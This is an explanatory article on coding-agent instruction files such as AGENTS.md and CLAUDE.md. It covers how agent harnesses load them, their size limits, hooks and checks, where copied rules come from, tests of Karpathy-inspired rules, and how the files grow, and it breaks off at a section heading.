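# How inherited and copied instruction files shape the behavior of coding agents

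## What agent instruction files are and how they reach the model

A coding agent is a program that works on a software project with some independence. A developer types a request, and the agent searches the code, edits files, runs the tests and reports back. Well-known examples are Claude Code (made by Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Each combines a large language model with a harness, the software that assembles the model's instructions, runs its tools and applies checks. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula agent = model + harness.

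The model starts every session with no memory of earlier ones and works only from its context window, the text it can take in at one time. Vendors measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and common sizes are 200,000 and 1 million. The harness begins the window with the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions on how the model should behave and use its tools, which users normally don't see. The request, the conversation and the contents of every file the agent opens then take up more of the window.

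An agent instruction file is a plain-text file that the harness finds on disk and puts into the model's context window, so that developers don't have to explain their project again in each session. Most are Markdown files with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. They mix descriptions of the project with rules for what the agent should or should not do. "API handlers live in `src/api/handlers/`" is a description, and "Run `npm test` before committing" is a rule. Anthropic gives both as examples of good entries because a reader can verify them.

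### From Cursor rules to AGENTS.md

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was among the first tools to offer such files. It began with a single `.cursorrules` file, since deprecated, and later added a directory of rules files. Claude Code used `CLAUDE.md`, and Google's Gemini CLI used `GEMINI.md`. A team whose members used different tools therefore had to keep the same guidance in files with different names.

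AGENTS.md was created to address that duplication. It is an open format that requires a specific file name but no particular structure, and its promoters describe it as a README for agents. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) dates Claude Code's release to February 2025, Codex's adoption of AGENTS.md to May 2025 and the format's specification to August 2025. Copilot's coding agent added support that same month (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions*, 2025).

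Claude Code went another year without supporting AGENTS.md. yurukusa's *AGENTS.md vs CLAUDE.md*, a developer's comparison page updated in June 2026, reported that the request for support had more than 5,270 reactions, the most of any open request for the product. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic added AGENTS.md support for projects without a CLAUDE.md, and five days later extended it to sessions that reach the model through cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock.

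In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) found that 73.7% of the projects that adopted instruction files between January and August 2025 started with CLAUDE.md, compared with 17.1% of those adopting them since May 2026. Most repositories with both CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md keep their instructions in one file and use the other to point to it. Of 2,388 such repositories, 1,540 have a CLAUDE.md that only points to AGENTS.md, 182 do the reverse, and 598 have separate content in each file.

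### How many projects have them

Zarzycki's figures come from a census of popular, active projects. On 16 October 2026 he listed the public GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars (bookmarks users give to projects they like), a change within the previous 90 days and one of thirteen main programming languages. He excluded forks and archived projects, which left 22,854 repositories, and checked the top-level directory of each for an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md.

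He found at least one of the two in 6,006 repositories, or 26.3%. The rate rises with popularity, from 23.2% in the lowest band of stars to 59.6% among the 89 most-starred projects. Among TypeScript projects, 40.8% have a file, compared with 13.0% of C projects. Counting other formats, such as Cursor's and Copilot's, raises the overall share only to 29.1%.

Earlier counts were lower. Galster and colleagues found configuration files for AI tools of any kind in 2,923 of 32,564 established repositories, about 9%. The two figures don't conflict, because Galster and colleagues included only projects that predate 2024, did not select for popularity, and collected their sample earlier in a period of rapid change. Neither figure covers private company code.

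The files are mostly short. Zarzycki measured a median of 818 words per repository, combining AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md and counting shared text once. A tenth of projects have fewer than 163 words and a tenth have more than 3,010. On average, 52.6% of a project's statements are rules, 29.8% are descriptions, and the rest are references such as commands and links. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the statements, and it agreed with a human reviewer on rule versus description in a little over four out of five cases. About a third of the files show some trace of a generator, a tool, another project or an AI-marked commit.

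### What the harness loads when a session starts

The tools look for different file names, and the lists overlap enough that one repository can feed several of them.

| Tool | Instruction files it looks for in a repository |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | `CLAUDE.md`, `.claude/CLAUDE.md`, `CLAUDE.local.md`, files in `.claude/rules/`; `AGENTS.md` if no CLAUDE.md applies |
| Codex | `AGENTS.override.md`, then `AGENTS.md`, then any other names the user configures |
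| GitHub Copilot | `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, files in `.github/instructions/`, `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `GEMINI.md` |
| Cursor | `AGENTS.md`, files in `.cursor/rules/` |
| Gemini CLI | `GEMINI.md`; other names through a setting |

Claude Code has the most elaborate scheme. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes four scopes, which load from the broadest to the most specific:

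1. A file that an organization's administrators install on each machine (on Linux, `/etc/claude-code/CLAUDE.md`). Developers cannot exclude it individually.
2. The developer's personal file, `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`, which applies to all of that person's projects.
3. The project's CLAUDE.md, which the team shares through version control.
4. `CLAUDE.local.md`, for one developer's private notes on one project.

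Each of these is a layer, one of several sources of instructions that the agent reads together. For the project and local scopes, Claude Code looks in the directory where the developer started it and in every directory above that. It orders the files it finds from the top of the file system downward, with each directory's local file after its shared one, and then joins everything into one text. Later files add to earlier ones without deleting anything.

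Claude Code loads some instructions only as the agent works. It loads a subdirectory's CLAUDE.md when the agent reads, writes or edits a file there. Files in `.claude/rules/` can specify a path pattern such as `src/api/**`, and those that do load only when the agent works with a matching file. A CLAUDE.md can also import other files, through up to four levels of reference. Imported files load together with the file that names them, so splitting a long file into imports makes it tidier but doesn't save any context.

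By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when the working directory and the directories above it contain no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md. The personal and administrator files do not affect this. As Anthropic documents, a developer who adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md stops Claude Code from loading the team's file, and has to change a setting to load both.

Codex loads instruction files in a simpler way, which OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes. It reads one personal file from `~/.codex`, then checks each directory from the project's root down to the one where the developer started it, reading at most one file from each. If a directory contains both AGENTS.override.md and AGENTS.md, Codex reads only the override. It joins the files from the root down, and does this only once, when it starts.

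Codex stops at the starting directory, so the instructions it loads depend on where the developer launches it. In OpenAI's example, a personal rule says to run `npm test` after changing JavaScript, and an override in `services/payments/` says to use `make test-payments` instead. A session that starts in the payments directory loads both rules. A session that starts at the root and then edits the payments service loads only the `npm test` rule at startup, and the other rule enters its context only if the agent opens the override file. Claude Code would load the nested file when the agent began working on the payments service.

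In its Copilot announcement, GitHub says that nested AGENTS.md files apply to their own parts of a project, but it gives no order among the five formats. Gemini CLI joins all the context files it finds and sends them with every prompt, according to a comparison by Inventive HQ. That behavior now matters mainly to companies, because Google ended the service for consumers in June 2026 and replaced it with the closed-source Antigravity CLI.

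### Size limits

Size limits are loose at startup and tighter later on. Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, saying that longer files use more context and reduce adherence to instructions, and Claude Code displays a warning above that length. It skips any file over 4 MiB, but that is on the order of a million tokens of English, so in practice nothing stops a startup file from growing.

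Files that load while the agent is working have a lower size limit. The limit is 40,000 characters with a 200,000-token context window, and 150,000 characters with a 1-million-token window on most current models. If a file exceeds the limit, the model gets the beginning and a note to read the rest with its file-reading tool, so the later rules are not in its context until it does.

Codex stops adding instruction files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, a limit users can raise. It works from the root down, so a large root file can use up the limit before Codex reaches the nested file closest to the work. Few projects will hit the limit by accident, since even a file at the census's 90th percentile, 3,010 words, is around 20 KB at six or seven characters a word.

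Instructions can also drop out of the model's context during a long session, even if nobody edits the files. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. According to Anthropic, the harness then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but nested files and files with path patterns are summarized with the rest of the conversation and aren't reloaded until the agent next touches a matching file.

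### Where the text lands

Vendor documentation describes intended behavior, but Barbaste and colleagues examined the programs themselves, reading roughly four million lines of source code from eleven systems. These include Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe from the model vendors, and open-source agents such as OpenCode, Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent. The researchers compared how each system builds its loop, prompt, tools, memory, safety controls, extensions and coordination between agents, but did not measure performance. Most of the versions date from July 2026. For Claude Code they had only a March snapshot that circulated after its source code was exposed, so the current documentation is the better guide to that product.

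Agents differ in where they put the project's instructions. Barbaste and colleagues list them as one section of the assembled prompt in Codex, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe and OpenCode, alongside sections such as the vendor's base text, details of the environment and a catalog of skills (packaged instructions that the agent loads only when a task needs them). Claude Code instead sends them right after the system prompt as a user message, the same way it sends a typed request. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of about 100 lines, builds its prompt from two templates and has no separate section for project instructions.

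The vendor's instructions can also change while the project's stay the same. OpenCode picks one of nine base prompts according to the model's name. Codex fetches a prompt for each model from OpenAI's servers while it runs, so OpenAI can change that prompt without the user installing anything. An AGENTS.md that nobody has edited for a year may therefore reach the model alongside vendor instructions quite different from the ones its author tested it with.

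### One assembled prompt

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a session with representative token counts, and four of its layers are enough to show the proportions.

| Layer | What it holds | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The vendor's instructions on behavior, tools and formatting | 4,200 |
| Personal CLAUDE.md | One developer's preferences for all projects | 320 |
| Project CLAUDE.md | Conventions, build commands, notes on architecture | 1,800 |
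| Request | "Fix the auth bug where users get 401 after token refresh" | 45 |
| Total | | 6,365 |

The request makes up less than 1% of what the model receives, and the two instruction files make up a third. At this point, a real session also contains notes the agent saved from earlier sessions (680 tokens), one-line descriptions of the available skills (450), details of the machine (280) and the names of external tools (120). These bring the total to 7,895 tokens, about 4% of a 200,000-token context window.

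The agent then opens `src/api/auth.ts`, which takes up 2,400 tokens. Because the path matches a pattern, Claude Code also adds a 380-token file of API conventions. Opening a test file adds another 290 tokens of testing rules. Before the agent has edited a line, its context holds 2,790 tokens of standing guidance from the developer and the team, about sixty times the length of the request. The guidance comes nowhere near filling the context window, and the source files take up far more room. But the developer who typed the 45-token request may not have written any of the guidance, and may not know that half of it is there.

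The harness can also load the same text more than once. A user's *Bug Report* on Cursor's forum, filed against a version from February 2026, describes a workspace with six folders, each a working copy of the same repository with the same rules file, marked to apply always. Cursor loaded all six copies of the file. Each was about 40 lines long, so every message carried about 200 redundant lines. The user found this by asking the model to list the rules it had received, which is weaker evidence than a log of the prompt. However, a reply in the thread confirmed that Cursor loads each folder's rules separately and does not remove duplicates. The suggested workaround was to delete the rules from five of the folders, but the rules would then be missing whenever someone opened one of those folders alone.

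An old startup script can also give Claude Code users two copies of AGENTS.md. Before September 2026, some users set up a script to print the file into the context at the start of each session because Claude Code did not read it. Claude Code now does, so Anthropic tells users to remove the script.

### Written rules and executable checks

The harness's role ends once it has loaded a rule into the context. The model processes the rule along with everything else in the window and may or may not follow it. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially with vague or conflicting instructions.

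An executable check is a program that detects or blocks violations of a rule without relying on the model to follow it. Examples include tests, linters (which scan code for errors and style violations) and hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed points in the agent's work. Suppose a team wants nobody to push code directly to the main branch. A line in CLAUDE.md is only advice, and the model may sometimes overlook it. A hook that runs before each command and blocks direct pushes to main enforces the rule even if the model has never seen it.

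A hook that runs before an action can prevent it, but one that runs afterwards can only repair or report the result. In Anthropic's sample session, a hook runs the formatter Prettier after every edit, so the code is styled correctly without a formatting rule in the prompt. The open-source agent Aider has a built-in check that looks for syntax errors, style problems and failing tests after each edit. It returns what it finds to the model for correction, up to three times by default.

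A requirement can often be either enforced by software or written as an instruction. Anthropic has organizations use settings to block commands or file paths and CLAUDE.md to guide behavior. Some rules can only be written as instructions, because a program can verify two-space indentation but can't test whether the agent preferred the simpler design.

Barbaste and colleagues compared releases from April and July 2026 and found that vendors had moved some policies on agent behavior from prompt text into configuration. They also found that Codex had copied Claude Code's hook names word for word. Galster and colleagues counted 1,305 repositories set up for Claude Code, of which 94.6% had an instruction file and only 3.2% had a hook. The hook figure understates the use of automated checks, because most established projects run their own tests and linters that are unrelated to agents. The counts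 still suggest that teams usually change their agent's behavior through written instructions.

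## Where the text comes from

A project's instruction file can contain rules that nobody on the project wrote. Coding tools draft whole files on request, frameworks add their own paragraphs, developers paste in rules they found elsewhere, and agents edit their own instruction files. A copied rule is one whose wording came from another project, a template, a shared collection or a generator.

The best figures on these routes come from Zarzycki's census of popular GitHub projects. He searched 5,998 instruction sets for traces of their origin and checked the files' version history. An instruction set is all the text in a project's top-level AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md.

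### Text that tools and agents write

When a developer runs `/init` in Claude Code or Codex, the agent looks through the repository and drafts an instruction file. Anthropic advises teams to run the command and then cut the draft down to what a new colleague would need on the first day. Cursor has a similar command, according to *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2026), a study of Cursor rules files.

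Zarzycki found the signature of an `/init` command in 948 instruction sets, or 15.8%. In 692 of them it is the exact opening line that Claude Code writes, and in 146 it is the set of headings that Codex uses. The share of instruction sets with a signature falls from 17.1% among the least-starred projects to 9.4% among the most-starred. A signature shows how a file began, but not how much of the original draft remains. After creating the files, projects edited 82.4% of those with a signature, about the same as the 81.7% for those without one.

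Generated instruction files also contain copied text. Their opening line is the same everywhere, but the model writes most of what follows from the project's own code, so the descriptions can be specific to the project even though no developer worded them. Controlled studies have produced conflicting results on whether such drafts help agents. Some files plainly went unreviewed. Jiang and Nam found a rules file that still contained the model's chat reply, beginning "Okay, I can help you summarize this pattern".

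Some development tools add text to the instruction file without being asked. Zarzycki found such blocks in 93 instruction sets (1.6%). In 44 of them, the block came from the development server of Next.js, a framework for building websites. The block contains a warning that the framework's current interfaces may differ from those in the model's training data. The build tools Turborepo and Nx, the Laravel Boost package and the issue tracker beads insert similar blocks. Each tool puts a marker around its text, which makes the blocks easy to count and lets a maintainer see which tool wrote them.

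Agents also add to the files. A Claude Code user can ask Claude to "remember" a rule, and Claude will append it to a CLAUDE.md file. Anthropic suggests adding a line whenever Claude makes the same mistake twice. The correction that prompted the line stays in the conversation, so a colleague who later opens the file sees only the rule unless someone also wrote down the reason.

Zarzycki estimated how often agents are involved by counting AI-marked commits, which are saved changes whose message or author address carries a coding agent's signature. Of the instruction sets, 17.7% began in such a commit and 36.4% had one later. Of all 106,279 commits that changed the files, 24.5% were AI-marked. These figures may overstate agents' role, because an agent may commit text that a person dictated, or understate it, because many agents leave no mark. Among projects with any recent AI-marked commits,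 88.0% had one from Claude, which probably reflects which tools sign their work as much as which tools people use.

### Text from templates, collections and other projects

A fork is a copy of an entire repository under another account, including its instruction file. Developers can also copy an instruction file by starting a new project from a template that contains one. The available studies provide little evidence about either route. Zarzycki excluded forks, as did Jiang and Nam, which is the usual way to avoid counting the same project twice. This is reasonable for a census, but it removes the clearest cases of inheritance. GitHub doesn't label projects made from a template as forks, so the samples probably include some that can't be identified.

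Developers can copy rules from public collections. One of the best known is awesome-cursorrules, a list of Cursor rules files sorted for reuse, which has 31,776 stars according to its SourcePulse entry. Jiang and Nam traced some of the rules in their sample to this collection and others to specific projects. Papermark, a document-sharing application, copied "You MUST use @trigger.dev/sdk/v3" from Trigger.dev, a service it depends on for background jobs. The shadcn-table project shared the line "Prefer iteration and modularization over code duplication" with other repositories built on similar technology.

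In the census, 205 instruction sets (3.4%) share at least one paragraph word for word with the files of two or more other owners. About half of these also contain generator text or a tool's block. Of the other 104, 32 share the same set of behavioral guidelines for coding agents. Only 60 sets (1.0%) are near-duplicates of another owner's set.

Skills are a useful comparison because many come from a public registry, so researchers can match a copy with its source. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, compared 23,199 skills in ordinary GitHub projects with 18,463 from the registry skills.sh. They paired skills with the same name and measured how much text each pair shared. They linked 16.0% of the project skills to the registry. In 70.3% of the linked pairs the texts were almost identical, and adopters never modified 53% of the reused skills afterwards. The method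 misses skills that someone renamed or heavily rewrote, so 16.0% is a minimum. Most of the project skills had no traceable source in the registry, even though developers can install a registry skill with one command.

### How much the census can detect

| Trace | Instruction sets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature of a generator | 948 | 15.8% |
| Block inserted by a tool | 93 | 1.6% |
| Paragraph shared with at least two other owners | 205 | 3.4% |
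| Near-duplicate of another owner's file | 60 | 1.0% |
| Any trace in the text | 1,166 | 19.4% |
| Created in an AI-marked commit | 1,054 | 17.7% |
| Any trace in the text, or created in an AI-marked commit | 1,967 | 33.1% |

The categories overlap, so the rows don't add up to the totals. The shares that rely on version history are calculated from 5,942 sets, because the other 56 had no history of their own.

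The last row counts 1,967 sets, at least 801 of them only because of an AI-marked first commit. An agent that writes a file for one project hasn't copied it from another, so the row doesn't show that a third of files are copied. Of the sets with a trace in the text, four in five have a generator signature. The only direct evidence of text moving between projects comes from the 3.4% with a shared paragraph and the 1.0% with a near-duplicate file, and even a shared paragraph may come from a common source that all the projects used.

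The true amount of copying is probably higher. The census covers only projects with at least 1,000 stars, and generator signatures become more common toward the bottom of that range. Zarzycki counted a shared paragraph only if it had at least 80 characters and appeared verbatim in the files of three owners. That excludes paragraphs that were reworded or shared by only two projects, and the shadcn-table rule, at 57 characters, would be too short by itself. Most generators leave no signature, so the 15.8% largely measures how often Claude Code's signature appears.

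Errors also occur in the other direction, though nobody knows how many. A team can use the same headings as Codex without ever running Codex. In *GHAgentFiles*, a 2026 dataset drawn from 27,717 repositories, Cardoen, Mens and Decan found "project overview" as a heading in 16.7% of instruction files and "architecture" in 15.3%. The same headings appear in the examples that tool makers publish, but they are also obvious names for those sections.

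Nothing in the census supports the belief, held by many developers, that most instruction files are copied. For that to be true, the methods would have to have missed far more copies than they caught. Most files could well contain some borrowed wording, but exact matching of long paragraphs can't show whether they do.

### Repeated lines in Cursor rules

Jiang and Nam looked for copying line by line and found more of it. They collected 401 open-source repositories with Cursor rules, after removing forks, archived projects and a few repositories that contained only empty files or exact duplicates. Across this sample, 19,917 lines, or 28.70% of the total, appeared identically in more than one place.

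The copying is uneven. Projects had 49.67 repeated lines on average, with a standard deviation of 164.20, so a few projects account for much of the total. Among repositories that weren't complete duplicates of another, the average share of repeated lines was 16.30%, and in the top ten it was above 96%.

The two studies measured different things, so these results don't contradict the census. A file with one borrowed line in ten adds to Jiang and Nam's count but may add nothing to Zarzycki's, which includes only whole paragraphs found in three places. Jiang and Nam also studied early users of Cursor rules, when collections of ready-made rules were an obvious place to start, and required only one star, while Zarzycki required a thousand. Line matching can also overstate copying, because two people can write the same short sentence independently.

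Repeated lines were most common among instructions about how the model should behave, such as when to ask questions or what steps to follow, while developers mostly wrote their own project descriptions. This makes sense because a rule like "ask before guessing" can be used in any codebase, unlike a description of one project. Copying is therefore concentrated in the rules that are hardest to check. A maintainer can see at once that a directory doesn't exist, but has no such test for whether the agent should be asking more questions.

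Jiang and Nam also compared programming languages. They report that C# projects had the highest average number of repeated lines about the project itself, 61.14, and suggest that developers in specialized fields copy from similar projects. But the sample had only seven C# repositories, and the standard deviation was 161.77, so one or two files could have produced the whole result.

### The four rules drawn from Karpathy's posts

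The most widely shared set of behavioral rules began as complaints that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted on 26 January 2026 after several weeks of programming with Claude. He wrote that models make wrong assumptions and carry on without checking, that they overcomplicate code, and that they sometimes change or remove code they don't understand and that is unrelated to the task. His post didn't include a rules file. Agentpedia (2026) points out, in a guide checked against the original post, that Karpathy had already tried some simple CLAUDE.md instructions against these habits, and the habits persisted.

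The next day Forrest Chang, a developer, created a GitHub repository called `forrestchang/andrej-karpathy-skills`. Its main content is a 65-line CLAUDE.md with four rules:

1. Think before coding: state assumptions, and ask when something is unclear.
2. Simplicity first: write the minimum code that solves the problem.
3. Surgical changes: touch only what the request requires.
4. Goal-driven execution: define what success looks like, then work until a check confirms it.

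The repository is now under the account of Multica, a platform for running coding agents that Chang promotes in the README. Multica's *Karpathy-Inspired Claude Code Guidelines* quotes Karpathy's complaints and presents the file as derived from them. Neither Karpathy nor Anthropic has endorsed the file. Chang worded the rules, although many people who share them call them Karpathy's.

Flowhat (2026) recorded about 111,962 stars and 11,178 forks for the repository on 5 May. By 30 October, Agentpedia found 226,645 stars and 22,632 forks, even though nobody had changed the repository since April. The README includes a command that appends the rules to a project's existing CLAUDE.md, and the repository also offers them as a Claude Code plugin and a Cursor rule. Other people have republished the rules; for example, Claude Marketplaces' *Karpathy Guidelines* page lists a copy under a different owner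 with three stars and 3,800 installations.

Stars and forks are a poor measure of use because someone can star or fork the repository without putting the rules into a working project. MCP Directory's *Karpathy's CLAUDE.md, Annotated* (2026) states that most templates on GitHub now have the same structure, a few numbered principles. Most instruction files in projects don't, though the claim may be true of templates. In Cardoen and colleagues' dataset, the tenth most common heading appears in 3.7% of instruction files, and none of the top ten is one of Chang's. In Zarzycki's census, 32 sets share the same behavioral guidelines, but he doesn't identify the text, so it may or may not be Chang's. In total, 205 sets share paragraphs verbatim, whatever the source. Neither study would count developers who put the rules in a personal file or install the plugin.

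### Did the rules reduce errors?

The figure usually cited with the rules comes from *Karpathy's 4 CLAUDE.md rules cut Claude mistakes from 41% to 11%* (Mnilax, 2026), an article posted on X in May. Mnilax reports tracking 50 tasks across 30 codebases for six weeks and counting a mistake whenever a task needed correction or a rewrite. According to the article, the four rules cut the mistake rate from 41% to 11%, and adding eight of Mnilax's own rules cut it to 3%.

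There is little reason to rely on these numbers. Mnilax did the counting, wrote eight of the rules, and published neither the tasks nor the data. The article is also inconsistent about the other four rules. Mnilax reports in the headline that they left mistakes in 11% of tasks, but writes early on that they cut mistakes to under 3% on tasks that suited them, and later that they closed about 40% of the failure modes. A fall from 41% to 11% would be a reduction of about three quarters.

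The numbers spread anyway, including to *Claude Code Pro Pack*, a downloadable set of twelve rules. It advertises a drop in mistakes from about 40% to about 3% and describes this in the first person as the result of running the original rules on more than 30 codebases. Agentpedia found no test results in Chang's repository and advises readers to treat any such percentage as unverified unless its author shows the method and data. Nobody appears to have repeated Mnilax's count.

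The four rules have had one controlled test, published before Mnilax's article. Zhenylenko (2026), in *Karpathy skills on OpenClaw*, took 40 medium-sized changes from OpenClaw, an open-source project, and had three agents carry out each one with and without the rules. The agents were Claude Code and Augment's Auggie, both running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex running GPT-5.4. For the runs with the rules, Zhenylenko added about 2,500 characters of rules text to the top of the project's existing 18,000-character AGENTS.md. Each configuration was run six times, and a language model graded the results on a scale from −1 to 1.

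| | Auggie | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Cost | −3% | −10% | −8% |
| Time | −3% | −7% | −7% |
| Tool calls | −3% | −8% | −6% |

The rules made the agents cheaper and faster but no better. All three wrote less unrequested documentation, so the rules did affect their behavior. Claude Code's score fell, and Zhenylenko compares the drop to switching from Opus to Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Claude Code also touched about 5% fewer files per task. Zhenylenko suggests, but didn't test, that the extra constraints made an already cautious agent explore too little. The rules made no significant difference on a second repository, whose instructions already included much of the same guidance.

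Zhenylenko works for Augment, which sells one of the agents, and hand-picked the 40 changes. A model graded the results, and the test added the rules to a long instruction file, so it can't show what they would do in a project with no instructions. Even so, it's hard to see how rules that eliminate three quarters of mistakes could leave correctness scores flat or slightly lower for all three agents.

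### What makes a rule cargo-culted

Critics of copied instruction files often call them cargo-culted. Programmers borrowed the term from accounts of Pacific islanders who built imitation airstrips after the Second World War in the hope that cargo planes would return. They use it for code that someone copies without understanding it. A cargo-culted rule in an instruction file is one that people adopt or keep without knowing why it was written or whether that reason applies to them.

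Whether a rule is cargo-culted depends on what the people who maintain the file know, not on where the rule came from or whether it works. If they can't say what problem the rule was meant to solve, or whether their project has that problem, the rule is cargo-culted. None of the studies above asked anyone these questions, so none of their percentages measures how many rules are cargo-culted. A team can understand a rule it copied, and a rule it wrote itself becomes cargo-culted if the team forgets the reason for it.

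Papermark's rule about `@trigger.dev/sdk/v3` is copied, but it fits the project, which uses Trigger.dev. The rule probably exists because models tend to write code for an older version of the library. If the maintainers know that and have checked which version they use, the rule isn't cargo-culted. It would be if somebody had pasted in Trigger.dev's whole rules file without reading it, though the rule would still be correct by luck.

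Mnilax gives an example of a rule that names the wrong tool. An agent following "Always use eslint" will try to run ESLint, a JavaScript linter, and fail if the project hasn't installed it. The rule is cargo-culted if it arrived in a template and nobody checked it. The missing tool is good evidence of this but not proof, because the team may have used ESLint until last month and forgotten to update the file when it switched to another linter. In that case, the maintainers know why the rule was there, but the rule is stale, meaning it was once right and no longer fits. The remedy is to correct the name of the tool.

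The hardest case is a rule that has no effect. Jiang and Nam found many lines like "Maintain module separation of concerns", which they describe as advice any experienced developer already knows. Suppose a model would write well-separated modules without that line. If the maintainers can't explain why they have the line, it is cargo-culted, even though it adds only a few tokens. If they added it because an earlier model kept producing thousand-line files, they know the reason and can check whether it still holds by removing the line and seeing what happens. They would need to run that test because a rule that seems to do nothing may still have an effect. In an experiment by Zhang (2026), randomly chosen rules raised an agent's success rate as much as expert-chosen ones did.

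## Why the files grow and rules are seldom removed

Few maintainers seem to run that kind of test. They edit their instruction files fairly often, but most edits add text. A rule that survives its first few edits tends to stay until someone replaces most of the file.

### How often maintainers edit the files

The published maintenance figures look contradictory. In his census, Zarzycki found that maintainers had edited 81.8% of instruction sets after creating them. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, sampled 1,000 repositories and found that 40.4% of the files whose changes they analyzed had only one recorded modification. Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, found that half of 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed.

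Much of the disagreement comes from which edits each study could detect. The 40.4% covers 448 files in 283 repositories. Shanto and colleagues counted only changes in AIDev, a dataset of pull requests (proposed changes for a project to review) submitted by coding agents, so they missed any edit that a developer committed directly. The one recorded event may also be the file's creation. Zarzycki used the files' commit histories and counted an edit to either AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Taken separately, 80.0% of AGENTS.md files and 67.7% of CLAUDE.md files have more than one commit. The CLAUDE.md figure is probably lower because so many of those files only point to AGENTS.md and rarely need changing.

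The age of the files matters too. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues studied AGENTS.md when the format was only months old. In the same year, *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories and found that 67.4% of Claude Code's files, 59.7% of Copilot's and 59.2% of Codex's had more than one commit. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest rate, from 83 projects built with AI code editors such as Cursor. Most of those projects were small, and many were only a few months old.

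| Study | Sample | Share with more than one version |
|---|---|---|
| Zarzycki | About 6,000 instruction sets, October 2026 | 82% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 2,303 files, 2025 | 59–67% |
| Shanto and colleagues | 448 files, agents' pull requests only | 60% (more than one recorded change) |
| Mohsenimofidi and colleagues | 155 AGENTS.md files, 2025 | 50% |
| Cai and colleagues | 325 rules files, October 2025 | 36% |

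Most instruction files have had few edits. Cardoen and colleagues collected 239,240 versions of 72,100 files, an average of 3.3 versions each, including the first. The edits also come close together. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues measured a median gap between commits of about one day for Claude Code and Codex files and about three days for Copilot files. In Shanto and colleagues' data, the median file has one contributor.

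### Most edits add text

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that a typical commit to a Claude Code file adds 57 words, while the median deletion is under 15 words for all three tools. Shanto and colleagues counted 4,297 added headings and 1,099 deleted ones, and additions outnumbered deletions in all 16 of their topic categories. That ratio may overstate how much existing files grow, because every heading in a newly created file would count as an addition. Cai and colleagues compared individual rules and found that 296 of 1,540 changes (19%) were deletions.

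Some edits do reverse an earlier decision. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues cite a commit to the AGENTS.md of rsyslog, a logging program, with the message "Agent shall no longer call stylecheck.sh".

But counts of commits, words and headings can't show how often this happens. A maintainer may edit a file 30 times without rereading the first ten rules. In *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026) plan to sort more than 10,000 commits by type of maintenance, but they have published only the study design. Measuring how long a rule lasts requires following it from one version to the next.

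### The lifetimes of 247,694 rules

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measures how long rules last in 1,867 public repositories from Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' list. Chakrabarti split every version of each CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and Copilot file into single imperatives, then used software to match each rule with its counterpart in the next version, allowing for small changes in wording. A rule with no counterpart counted as removed. In a hand-checked sample of 50 pairs of versions, all the software's matches were correct, and it found 93.3% of the true matches. This method produced 247,694 rule lifetimes, measured in commits to the file.

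The number of rules in a file more than tripled on average, growing 226% from the first version. Outside large rewrites, files gained a net 4.7 rules per commit. The average rule was only about 5% longer at the end than at the start, so files grew mainly by gaining rules. The median file ended with 39 rules, and a tenth had about 131 or more.

The tripling is an average, and the median increase among files with more than one version was only about 19%. The number of rules rose in 64.3% of repositories and fell in 26.6%. A minority of fast-growing files must therefore account for much of the average. Growth also slowed over time, with the cumulative increase reaching 102.5% a quarter of the way through a file's history, 179.3% at the halfway point and 221.5% at the end. Large rewrites probably explain part of the slowdown.

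Of the 125,270 rules that disappeared, 67.2% did so in rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least 75% of the rules in a file that had five or more. Another 682 rules moved to a different file. Maintainers deleted the remaining 40,355, about a third of the total, in smaller edits.

A typical rewrite, of the 1,077 in total, removed 52 rules and added 12, and three in ten left the file empty. Only 5.0% of the commit messages mentioned that the file was too long or needed trimming, and none mentioned that it had stopped working. However, commit messages are weak evidence of motive. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) cites a study by Tafreshipour and colleagues which found that developers often documented prompt changes poorly.

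Files start growing again after a rewrite, but they gain fewer rules per commit than before. Chakrabarti followed 52 files for ten commits before and after their first rewrite. The median file lost 73.1% of its rules in the rewrite, and ten commits later it was still 60.7% below its earlier size. Chakrabarti reports faster growth after the rewrite, 4.8% per commit compared with 2.8% before, but the later rate is relative to a much smaller file. Measured against its size just before the rewrite, the median file grew by about 21 percentage points in the ten commits before and about 12 in the ten after.

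Some of the regrowth restores old rules. When maintainers added a rule that restated one the file had once contained, a rewrite had removed the original in 60% of cases. Chakrabarti takes this as a sign that files regain rules that rewrites cut. The 60% figure is weak evidence that rewrites are especially careless, because rewrites account for 67.2% of all rule disappearances.

### A model of forgotten reasons

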